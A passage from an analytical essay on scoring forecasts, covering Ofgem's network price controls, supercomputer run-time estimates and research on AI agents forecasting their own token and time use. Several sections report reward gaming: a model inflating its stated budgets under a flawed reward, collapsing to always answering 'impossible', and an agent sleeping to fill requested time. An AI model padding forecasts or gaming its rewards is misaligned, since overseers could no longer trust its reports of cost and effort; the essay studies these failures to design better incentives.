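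Lower spending can also mean a company did less work. Ofgem notes that in some categories, companies replaced less equipment as they responded to the incentives. The industry still delivered 109% of its overall targets for maintaining and improving equipment, and customers had 19% fewer interruptions by the end of the period. That suggests the savings didn't come mainly from neglect, at least in the short run. For the next price control, Ofgem began requiring companies to measure and report changes in the condition of their equipment, so it could detect savings that only postponed necessary work. An approver would need similar checks on an agent's finished work before treating low token use as a success.

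The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, criticised the price controls as a whole. Its report *Electricity networks* (2020) found that the companies had provided a good service, but that Ofgem had set targets too low and budgets too high, and had made this worse by lengthening the controls from five years to eight. At least £800 million of the excess came from Ofgem's poor estimates of financing costs, which were unrelated to the companies' forecasts of their spending.

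### Changing the rules after the forecasts

Ofgem also changed the rewards for electricity distribution after companies had submitted their plans. Under the original rules, a company whose forecast matched the benchmark would break even if it spent what it had forecast. Ofgem then cut its benchmarks by about £750 million, because it expected lower price rises and larger savings from smart grid technology than the companies did. After the cut, no company would have earned a reward for its forecast, so Ofgem raised the break-even point from 100% to 102.9% of the benchmark.

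British Gas Trading, which pays the network companies to deliver its electricity, appealed. As *British Gas Trading Limited* records, it argued that the change couldn't improve forecasts that companies had already made, and that companies would now expect Ofgem to soften later penalties too. Ofgem replied that companies would have less reason to forecast carefully next time if it changed the rules afterwards and removed every reward.

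Both sides were arguing about future forecasts, but British Gas had a good point about the current ones. Based on Ofgem's table, the change gave every company about 1.7% of its benchmark, or £290 million in total, whatever it had forecast, so it gave companies no reason to forecast better. The authority partly upheld this complaint and cut the companies' revenue by about £105 million, according to *Electricity distribution*, an account of the case by the economics consultancy Oxera.

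### Why Ofgem dropped the scheme

Ofgem abandoned the scheme for transmission and gas distribution in 2019. According to its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), the main reason was that the scheme needs a benchmark independent of companies' forecasts, which Ofgem didn't have in these sectors. Without one, Ofgem couldn't tell whether a forecast was ambitious or whether later savings came from real efficiency. It also considered the scheme complex and often misunderstood.

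The network companies disagreed about whether the scheme had failed. One thought it had worked better than no incentive. Several respondents said it could have worked better if Ofgem had explained the design earlier. In transmission and gas distribution, Ofgem hadn't set out the detailed rewards before companies submitted their plans, so the companies couldn't work out exactly what padding would cost them. Ofgem doubted that publishing the details earlier would have solved the problem. But the record in these sectors doesn't clearly show how companies respond to a proper score they understand.

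Ofgem also looked at a rule used by Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. A company whose forecast was 10% above Ofwat's baseline would keep 40% of any savings and bear 60% of any overspending. A company whose forecast was 20% below the baseline would keep 65% of savings and bear 50% of overspending. This rule isn't proper. In Ofgem's example, the lowest forecast does at least as well as any other at every level of actual spending, so companies have an incentive to forecast low whatever they believe. The main thing stopping them would be the fear that the regulator might use a low forecast to cut their allowance.

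Ofgem's replacement scheme put less weight on the forecast. Ofgem planned to let companies keep or bear 50% of the difference on costs it could estimate confidently without relying on the companies, and 15% on the rest. A company with 60% of its costs in the first group would have an overall rate of 36%. Companies could move costs into that group by providing independent evidence, such as past spending or prices from competitive bidding. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to base incentives on actual token counts from similar tasks, and to rely less on the agent's own forecast when no such record exists.

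A separate Business Plan Incentive would reward good plans and penalize poor ones. Ofgem first proposed a fixed penalty for any forecast more than 4% above its own estimate. One network company pointed out that a company already expecting to exceed this limit would lose nothing more by inflating its plan heavily. Seven respondents objected to such sharp cut-offs, and Ofgem modified the design.

The gap between requests and allowances barely narrowed in the next round. Oxera's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* reports that Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline spending companies requested, compared with 84% in the previous round, even though six of the eight companies earned rewards for their plans. Oxera's *RIIO-ED2 Final Determinations* reports that Ofgem set electricity distribution allowances for 2023 to 2028 at 11.8% below companies' requests. These gaps don't measure padding directly, because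 a regulator can also cut a request that isn't padded.

### Run times on shared supercomputers

Supercomputer users make far more forecasts than network companies do, and the system records exactly how long each job ran. A short estimate can help a job start sooner, but the system kills a job that runs longer than its estimate. Users therefore have a reason to be accurate and a stronger reason not to estimate too low.

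Records from three IBM supercomputers in the late 1990s show the result:

| Location | Jobs | Jobs that used all the time requested | Jobs that ran for less than 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 79,296 | 6.1% | 23.4% |
| Stockholm | 28,490 | 12.6% | 32.9% |
| San Diego | 67,665 | 4.4% | 29.1% |

The system killed nearly all jobs that used their full requested time. Among jobs that ran for at least 90 seconds and finished normally, the share of requested time used was spread fairly evenly between zero and 100%. The estimates were therefore poor predictions of run time but reasonable upper limits.

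Users could have produced this pattern without padding their requests, because a rule that kills jobs for running over gives them a reason to request a high quantile of the run time. If a user were as uncertain about a job's run time as the agent is about token use on the refactoring job, the honest 95% quantile would be 3.16 times the median. If users requested that quantile, half of all such jobs would use less than a third of the requested time.

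Crashes also make honest estimates look padded. In Stockholm, 22.4% of jobs ended before all their processors were running at the same time, most likely because they failed as soon as they loaded. If a user correctly estimates that a program needs three hours but it crashes after ten seconds, the user appears to have greatly overestimated. An agent that gives up early on a task would appear to have overestimated in a similar way.

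Users also widen the gap by choosing round values. If a user expects a job to take 70 minutes and normally picks either one hour or two, they have to pick two, because the system would kill the job after one.

Automatic predictions, by contrast, were sometimes too low. On the Cornell machine, researchers estimated run times from the average of a user's earlier runs of the same program, plus one and a half standard deviations. Without that history, they used data from the whole machine. These estimates tracked actual run times better than the users' estimates did, but if they had been used as limits, 19.2% of the jobs that had finished normally would have been killed. This is why Tsafrir and colleagues kept users' estimates as the limit after which a job was killed.

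Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004) tested how much of the inaccuracy in supercomputer users' estimates came from fear that the system would kill their jobs. They removed that threat, offered a tangible reward for accuracy and asked users for estimates. About half of the users gave a better estimate, but average inaccuracy fell only from 61% to 57%, according to Cynthia Bailey Lee's doctoral thesis, *On the user-scheduler relationship in high-performance computing*. Lee therefore rejects the common belief that users deliberately inflate their estimates, which the thesis calls the Padding Hypothesis.

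This is close to the test for padding suggested earlier, in which an approver fixes an agent's budget in advance but still scores its forecast. Removing the threat and adding the reward should both have made estimates more accurate, so the small improvement is good evidence that fear of termination wasn't the main cause of the error. Some users may still have had the information to do better but decided that the reward wasn't worth the effort. The researchers also changed both incentives together, so we can't tell which one led half the users to improve.

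If users' estimates are inaccurate mainly because they don't know how long their jobs will take, harsher penalties would mostly punish them for not knowing. Better information should help more, and it can be simple. In a doctoral thesis on scheduling, Tsafrir found that recent data mattered more than a long history of similar jobs. An approver could show an agent the token counts from its latest runs before asking for a forecast.

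## How well AI agents forecast their own costs, before and after training

Like the supercomputer users, AI agents forecast poorly even when padding their forecasts would gain them nothing. But they usually underestimate how many tokens they will need.

### Forecasts made before a coding task

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source software. Each agent could search the code and run the existing tests, but it had to forecast the tokens it would need instead of fixing the bug. It divided the job into stages, such as reading, debugging and checking, and estimated the input and output tokens for each. The researchers collected three forecasts per bug from every model and compared them with the tokens that model used when it tried to fix the bug.

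The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means the forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation in use. For most models, the correlation was lower for input tokens than for output tokens, though Kimi K2 reached 0.38 on input. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the others on both.

All eight models forecast too few tokens. They underestimated input tokens the most, with forecasts staying in a narrow range while actual use rose into the millions. This is probably because the agent rereads its whole history at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens of text, 20 steps use 420,000 input tokens, but 40 steps use 1.64 million. An agent that expects half as many steps as it needs will therefore forecast about a quarter of the input tokens it uses.

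The wording of the prompt may also explain some of the underestimation, though not the low correlations. The prompt asked for an estimate without saying whether it should be the mean, the median or something else. An agent that gave the single most likely figure for the refactoring job would answer 613,000 tokens, and actual use would be higher 76% of the time.

The prompt also included a worked example that ended in a forecast of 1.27 million tokens. Bai and colleagues removed the example to check whether this figure had pulled the forecasts down. Without it, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still followed the instructions reliably. Their forecasts fell even further below actual use, and the correlations dropped to between 0.12 and 0.21. A single example had helped these two models, which supports showing an agent recent token counts before it forecasts.

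GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many tokens on the forecast as on the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 32% as many. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task, without forecasting better. An agent that gets approval could reuse some of what it read while forecasting, but in this test the forecast and the fix were separate runs.

### How much of the error is chance

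The thirtyfold gap between two runs of the same task is an extreme case. On average, the longest of four runs used about twice as many tokens as the shortest. If token use is lognormal, a twofold gap implies a log standard deviation of about 0.3. A forecaster who knew each bug's median token use would then be within about 25% of actual use in half of all runs.

The agent is much more uncertain than this about the refactoring job, where the log standard deviation is 0.7. If chance contributes a log standard deviation of only 0.3, about four-fifths of the agent's variance comes from not knowing what this particular job typically takes, and a better forecaster could reduce that part. Resource use did vary more between runs for the most demanding bugs, so chance probably matters more for large jobs.

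Failure is another source of forecast error. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 bugs that none of them fixed than on the 230 that all of them fixed. The difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi K2. In the runs that used more tokens, the models also repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. An agent that forecasts as if it will succeed therefore tends to underestimate its token use, because it leaves out the extra tokens used in long, failed attempts.

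### Comparison with a statistical model

An approver could instead get its forecast from a model trained on past runs. Ouyang and colleagues trained such a model and compared its forecasts with the agents' own on 144 of the SWE-bench bugs. The table shows the average error of forecasts made before work began, in thousands of tokens. The first column is the error from always guessing the median of past tasks.

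| Agent | Median of past tasks | Agent's own forecast | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 179 | 152 | 144 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 139 | 151 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 193 | 164 | 158 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 232 | 195 | 213 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 284 | 221 | 192 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 302 | 265 | 272 |

The agents' errors were 12% to 22% smaller than those of the constant guess, so they did learn something useful from inspecting the code. They beat the statistical model in three of six cases. Their ranges were much worse than their medians. Before work started, their 90% ranges contained about half of the actual token counts. Once work had begun, that share rose only to 77%, compared with 91% for the statistical model. An approver might therefore do well to take the median from the agent and set the width of the range from the agent's past errors.

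The statistical model's main advantage comes after the run starts. It updates its forecast after every step, which takes about 33 milliseconds per run in total and uses no tokens. Across four kinds of task, its error at these updates was 28% lower than that of the best rival method for each kind, though its error before the start was 2% higher. The model tracks how much text each stage adds and multiplies that by the number of later steps that will have to reread it, an effect the agents seem to miss.

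This forecaster needs similar runs to learn from. On a new set of office-assistant tasks, its error in forecasting the rest of a run was 1.47 times the agent's. After training on 20 of the new tasks, the ratio fell to 0.85. The agent's own forecast is therefore most useful on unfamiliar work, where an approver also has the least evidence for checking it.

The statistical model's forecast isn't fully independent of the agent, because one of the model's inputs is the number of unfinished items on the agent's to-do list. If budgets depended on the forecast, an agent could get more tokens by writing a longer list.

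### Forecasts revised during the work

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents forecast better once they can see how a task is going. They used coding problems from SWE-bench, questions that require web-style searches, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and storage. They recorded each agent working without a budget limit, then replayed the recording up to each step and asked the same model how much more it would use. The model could answer with a range or say that the task couldn't be finished within a stated limit.

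The run was already over when the agent made its forecast, so the agent couldn't adjust its resource use to match. The design therefore tests only how accurately the agent predicts that use.

The table shows how often the ranges contained the true figure on runs that succeeded:

| Agent | Coding | Search | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 23% | 46% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 37% | 45% | 17% |
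| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44% | 21% | 36% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 21% | 9% | 50% |
| Qwen3 235B | 7% | 0% | 11% | 17% |

These figures are low, but they don't measure calibration exactly because the prompt set no target coverage rate. Agents had to give a range "as tight as possible" that still covered the true value, so one agent might have aimed for 90% coverage and another for 50%.

In all 20 combinations of agent and task, and at every stage of the run, when an agent's predicted range missed the actual token use, it was more often too low than too high. The researchers counted only the new tokens at each step, so rereading can't fully explain the low forecasts. The weaker models were more optimistic than the stronger ones.

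Seeing more of the run changed the agents' judgments but didn't reliably improve them. Gemini became much better at telling which Sokoban runs would finish within the limit, but Qwen's later judgments on coding tasks were worse than its first ones. Skill at the task was only weakly correlated with skill at forecasting, at about 0.35. On search questions, Claude Opus gave the most correct answers, but Claude Sonnet's forecast ranges contained the true figure more often.

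### Stopping hopeless runs early

The agents were also slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still called the task possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts turned sharply pessimistic only in the last fifth of a run.

Even so, stopping a run the first time the agent called it impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs. Lin and colleagues estimate that this would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings varied greatly by task:

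| Agent | Coding | Search | Sokoban | Warehouse | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 4% | 11% | 42% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 0% | 28% | 74% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 20% | 0% | 31% | 91% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 0% | 48% | 71% | 56% |
| Qwen3 235B | 7% | 19% | 13% | 85% | 39% |

The warehouse test raises the totals considerably, and it is the least natural of the four. The researchers chose its targets after each run had finished and put half of them out of reach. It produced 545 of the 562 false alarms. The coding results are more relevant to an approver, with savings of 7% to 51% and no false alarms on runs that succeeded. The calculation leaves out the tokens needed to ask the question at every step, which would reduce the savings.

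These agents had no reason to hide that they thought a task was impossible, since saying so had no consequences. If that answer ended the run, an agent rewarded for finishing tasks would have a reason to avoid it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) sets a related training goal, which is for the agent to state at each step the probability that the whole task will succeed. An approver could use that probability to schedule a check-in well before the agent gave up, but the approver would still need a cost forecast.

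### Training a model to give ranges

Lin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B in two stages to forecast token use on a simpler version of Sokoban. In supervised training, the model learned from 794 examples with correct answers, each either "impossible" or a range around the true number of remaining tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model gave its own answers and received a reward for good ones.

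Supervised training quickly taught the model to tell possible tasks from impossible ones, raising its accuracy from 25.5% to about 90% on a test set split equally between the two. Its forecast ranges improved less. They contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% of the time after both training stages, in the best-known result. In that result, the midpoint of the range was typically off by 28%.

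Skipping the supervised stage made training collapse. The model learned to answer "impossible" every time, which earned a small but certain reward. In another attempt, it classified 90.5% of the tasks correctly but never produced a valid range, giving single numbers instead.

The same two-stage method gave mixed results elsewhere. The ranges contained the true figure 57% of the time on search questions and 79% of the time in the warehouse. On coding tasks, the trained model produced no usable ranges. Two other small models trained on Sokoban learned to classify tasks, but none of their ranges contained the true figure.

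Little of the improvement carried over to new tasks. On tasks they hadn't been trained on, models kept 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on their training task, scoring between 0.026 and 0.090. By comparison, the model that always answered "impossible" had earned 0.100 on the main Sokoban test. Training an agent to forecast its resource needs for one kind of work is therefore unlikely to produce good forecasts for another.

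### A reward that favors narrow ranges

Lin and colleagues conclude that precise ranges are hard because they require reasoning that the models lack. Their reward suggests another explanation, at least for the trained models. On a possible task that goes on to use r tokens, a range from L to H earns

1.8 × [1 − (H − L)/r] if r lies in the range and the range is no wider than r,

and nothing otherwise. Correctly answering "impossible" earns 0.2.

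Suppose the model knows that the task is possible and that its cost is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200 tokens. Averaging the reward over the costs inside the range gives

1.8 × (H − L) × [1 − ln(H/L)]/100.

For any given width, the ratio H/L is smallest when the range sits as high as possible, so the best H is 200. Setting the derivative with respect to L to zero then gives

200/L + ln(200/L) = 2,

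and so L is about 128.

| Range | Chance of containing the cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 100% | 0.55 |
| 105 to 195 | 90% | 0.62 |
| 128 to 200 | 72% | 0.72 |
| 150 to 200 | 50% | 0.64 |

The model scores best by leaving out the 28% of outcomes that use the fewest tokens. This might be acceptable if the share were fixed, because the approver would know what the range meant, but the share depends on how the outcomes are distributed. If token use were equally likely to be anything from 150 to 200, the best range would cover every outcome. For the refactoring job, the best range runs from about 780,000 to 1.24 million tokens and contains the actual use only about 27% of the time. A calibrated 90% range, from 316,000 to 3.16 million, would score almost nothing because its width is greater than nearly every possible outcome.

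A reward like this isn't proper for any fixed pair of quantiles. The training results are consistent with the problem:

| Supervised training on ranges of | Stage | Ranges containing actual use | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1,000 tokens | Supervised only | 97% | 0.073 |
| ±100 tokens | Supervised only | 53% | 0.095 |
| ±100 tokens | With reinforcement learning | 13% | 0.126 |
| ±30% | Supervised only | 37% | 0.210 |
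| ±30% | With reinforcement learning | 47% | 0.264 |
| ±10% | Supervised only | 26% | 0.277 |
| ±10% | With reinforcement learning | 28% | 0.289 |

The model with the highest reward gave ranges that missed almost three-quarters of the time. In one case, reinforcement learning raised the reward while the share of successful ranges fell from 53% to 13%. The 47% figure therefore shows how well one model did under a reward that did little to encourage covering more outcomes, so it doesn't measure how well a model of this size can forecast.

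The reward also encourages optimism about whether a task is possible. In the 100-to-200 example, the best range earns 0.72 if the task is possible, while "impossible" earns 0.2 if it is not. The model therefore earns more on average by giving a range whenever it thinks the chance of success is above 22%. Lin and colleagues chose these weights to stop the model from calling everything impossible, but an approver would read the range as a sign that the agent expects to finish.

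The interval score described earlier would fix the first problem, because when the approver asks for 90%, the best range for the 100-to-200 task is always 105 to 195. The model would still have to learn the format. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents to forecast events in the outside world, using a Brier score and a separate reward for correct formatting. It proves that, under its assumptions, the formatting reward doesn't change the best forecast. Separate rewards might also work for token ranges, but unlike an agent forecasting its own token use, those agents had no control over the events they forecast.

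### Training a model to keep to its own budget

A model that forecasts the length of its own answer can also control that length. In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models to state a token budget before solving a mathematics problem and then write a solution of about that length. They aimed to shorten the long, repetitive reasoning that such models often produce and to let users know how long they would have to wait.

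Let b be the budget, ℓ the length of the solution and α the tolerance. A correct answer earns

0.5 + 0.25 × [1 + cos(π(ℓ − (1 − α)b)/(2αb))]

if its length is within αb of the budget, and 0.5 otherwise. The reward peaks at 1 when the solution is as short as the tolerance allows. For a wrong answer, the reward runs from −0.5 to 0 and favors longer solutions, to encourage the model to keep trying. A further 0.4 comes off if the budget exceeds a reference length. The numbers ensure that a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

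This formula pays the model to pad its budget. Suppose the model solves a problem correctly in 900 tokens, and the reference length is high enough not to matter:

| Budget stated (tokens) | Reward with 50% tolerance | Reward with 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 1,200 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 1,800 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With a 50% tolerance, the best budget is twice what the model uses. Li and colleagues saw their model first learn to match its budget to its answer, and later inflate the budget so that its answers fell near the lower limit. Researchers have rarely observed a model learning to pad this directly. The padding came from a flaw in the reward rather than a desire for more resources.

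One of the two safeguards was to shrink the tolerance steadily during training, from 600% to 10%. At the end, the best budget was only 11% above the length of the answer. When the tolerance was fixed at 20% from the start, the model settled on budgets that were too small, and its accuracy on a set of hard competition problems was 10.0%, compared with 21.1% when the tolerance shrank gradually.

The other safeguard was a reference length, which was the length of the original model's solution if that solution was correct. This ties the budget to something the model can't change during training. Ofgem similarly needed a benchmark that didn't depend on the companies' forecasts. The reference limits padding but doesn't prevent it. In the 900-token example with a 50% tolerance, a reference of 1,500 would cut the reward for an 1,800-token budget to 0.60, but the model could still state 1,500 and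 earn 0.99. If the original model had answered wrongly, there was no limit, so padding was least restricted on the hardest problems.

The training did make answers much shorter. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the results on three sets of problems, from easiest to hardest, were:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
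|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.1% | 2,865 | 74.9% | 5,327 | 22.2% | 14,444 |
| Format and correctness only | 84.6% | 1,258 | 76.3% | 3,123 | 20.0% | 11,095 |
| Full reward | 84.1% | 1,232 | 78.5% | 2,327 | 21.1% | 4,288 |

On the easiest problems, nearly all the shortening of answers came without any reward for keeping to a budget. On the hardest, the budget reward cut answer length by a further 61% with no loss of accuracy. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model also roughly halved the length of its answers without losing accuracy.

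Reinforcement learning made the model good at meeting its budgets. In one version, the share of solutions to a broad set of mathematics problems that came within 50% of the budget rose from 41% before training to 96% after it. This doesn't show that the model knew how many tokens a problem needed, because it could meet its budget by writing more or less. Training taught it to treat the forecast as a commitment and adjust its token use to match, which is mostly useful.

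Li and colleagues' data show that the budget acts as a commitment. When they filled in the budget themselves, with values from 50 to 2,000 tokens, larger budgets led to longer answers to the same problems, which wouldn't have happened if the budget were only a prediction. Problem difficulty also affected both budgets and answer lengths. The model set larger budgets for harder problems, and it wrote longer answers to hard problems than to easy ones even with the same budget filled in.

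An approver could use this method to test whether an agent adjusts its token use to match its forecast. On a random sample of tasks, the approver would replace the forecast in the agent's notes with a higher one, keep the actual budget fixed, and see whether token use rose. The sample must be large enough to average out the differences between runs.

A developer who only wants agents to stay within a budget doesn't need a forecast from them. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) compares rewards for agents whose limit is set by someone else. Some of these rewards penalize all resource use from the first action, while others penalize only use beyond the limit. These agents can't inflate a forecast because they don't make one, but the person who sets the limit must already know roughly how much the task should use.

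### Newer agents and control over time

The strongest agents can now also hit a time target. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three recent agents 222 tasks and asked them to work on each for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. A timer outside the agent's workspace recorded how long the agent ran.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in run time when asked for 16 times longer |
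|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, however much time was requested, except on open-ended work, where there is always something more to improve. Astra came close to the requested time on nearly every kind of task, but it did not always spend that time working. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed and could classify, the agent explicitly slept after it appeared to have finished.

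The sleeping shows that an agent can fill time while using few tokens. It isn't evidence that these agents would cheat an approver, because they were following an instruction to work for the full period and nobody had scored them on a forecast. But if the approver scored forecasts of run time, an agent could finish early and sleep until its forecast came true, without using any extra tokens. A use charge on tokens wouldn't penalize this, so a forecast of time needs a separate charge on time.

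In a separate test, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents to predict how long they would take if left to work normally. The forecasts were mostly too high, as in the earlier tests of run time, whereas agents underestimate their token use. An approver therefore can't use an agent's bias on one resource to correct its forecasts of another.

The agents also depended on outside information to judge time. When they estimated how long a finished run had taken, their typical error grew 1.9 times for Fable, 2.5 times for Astra and 5 times for Sol if the time cues were removed from the record. So an agent probably also needs to see a running count of its tokens, both to revise its forecast and to learn from the result.

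Astra would probably get the best scores of the three if an approver scored the agents on run times they chose themselves. But the approver would learn more about the work from Fable's run times, because they depend mostly on the task. The better an agent is at hitting a target run time, the less an approver can learn from an accurate forecast about what the task required.
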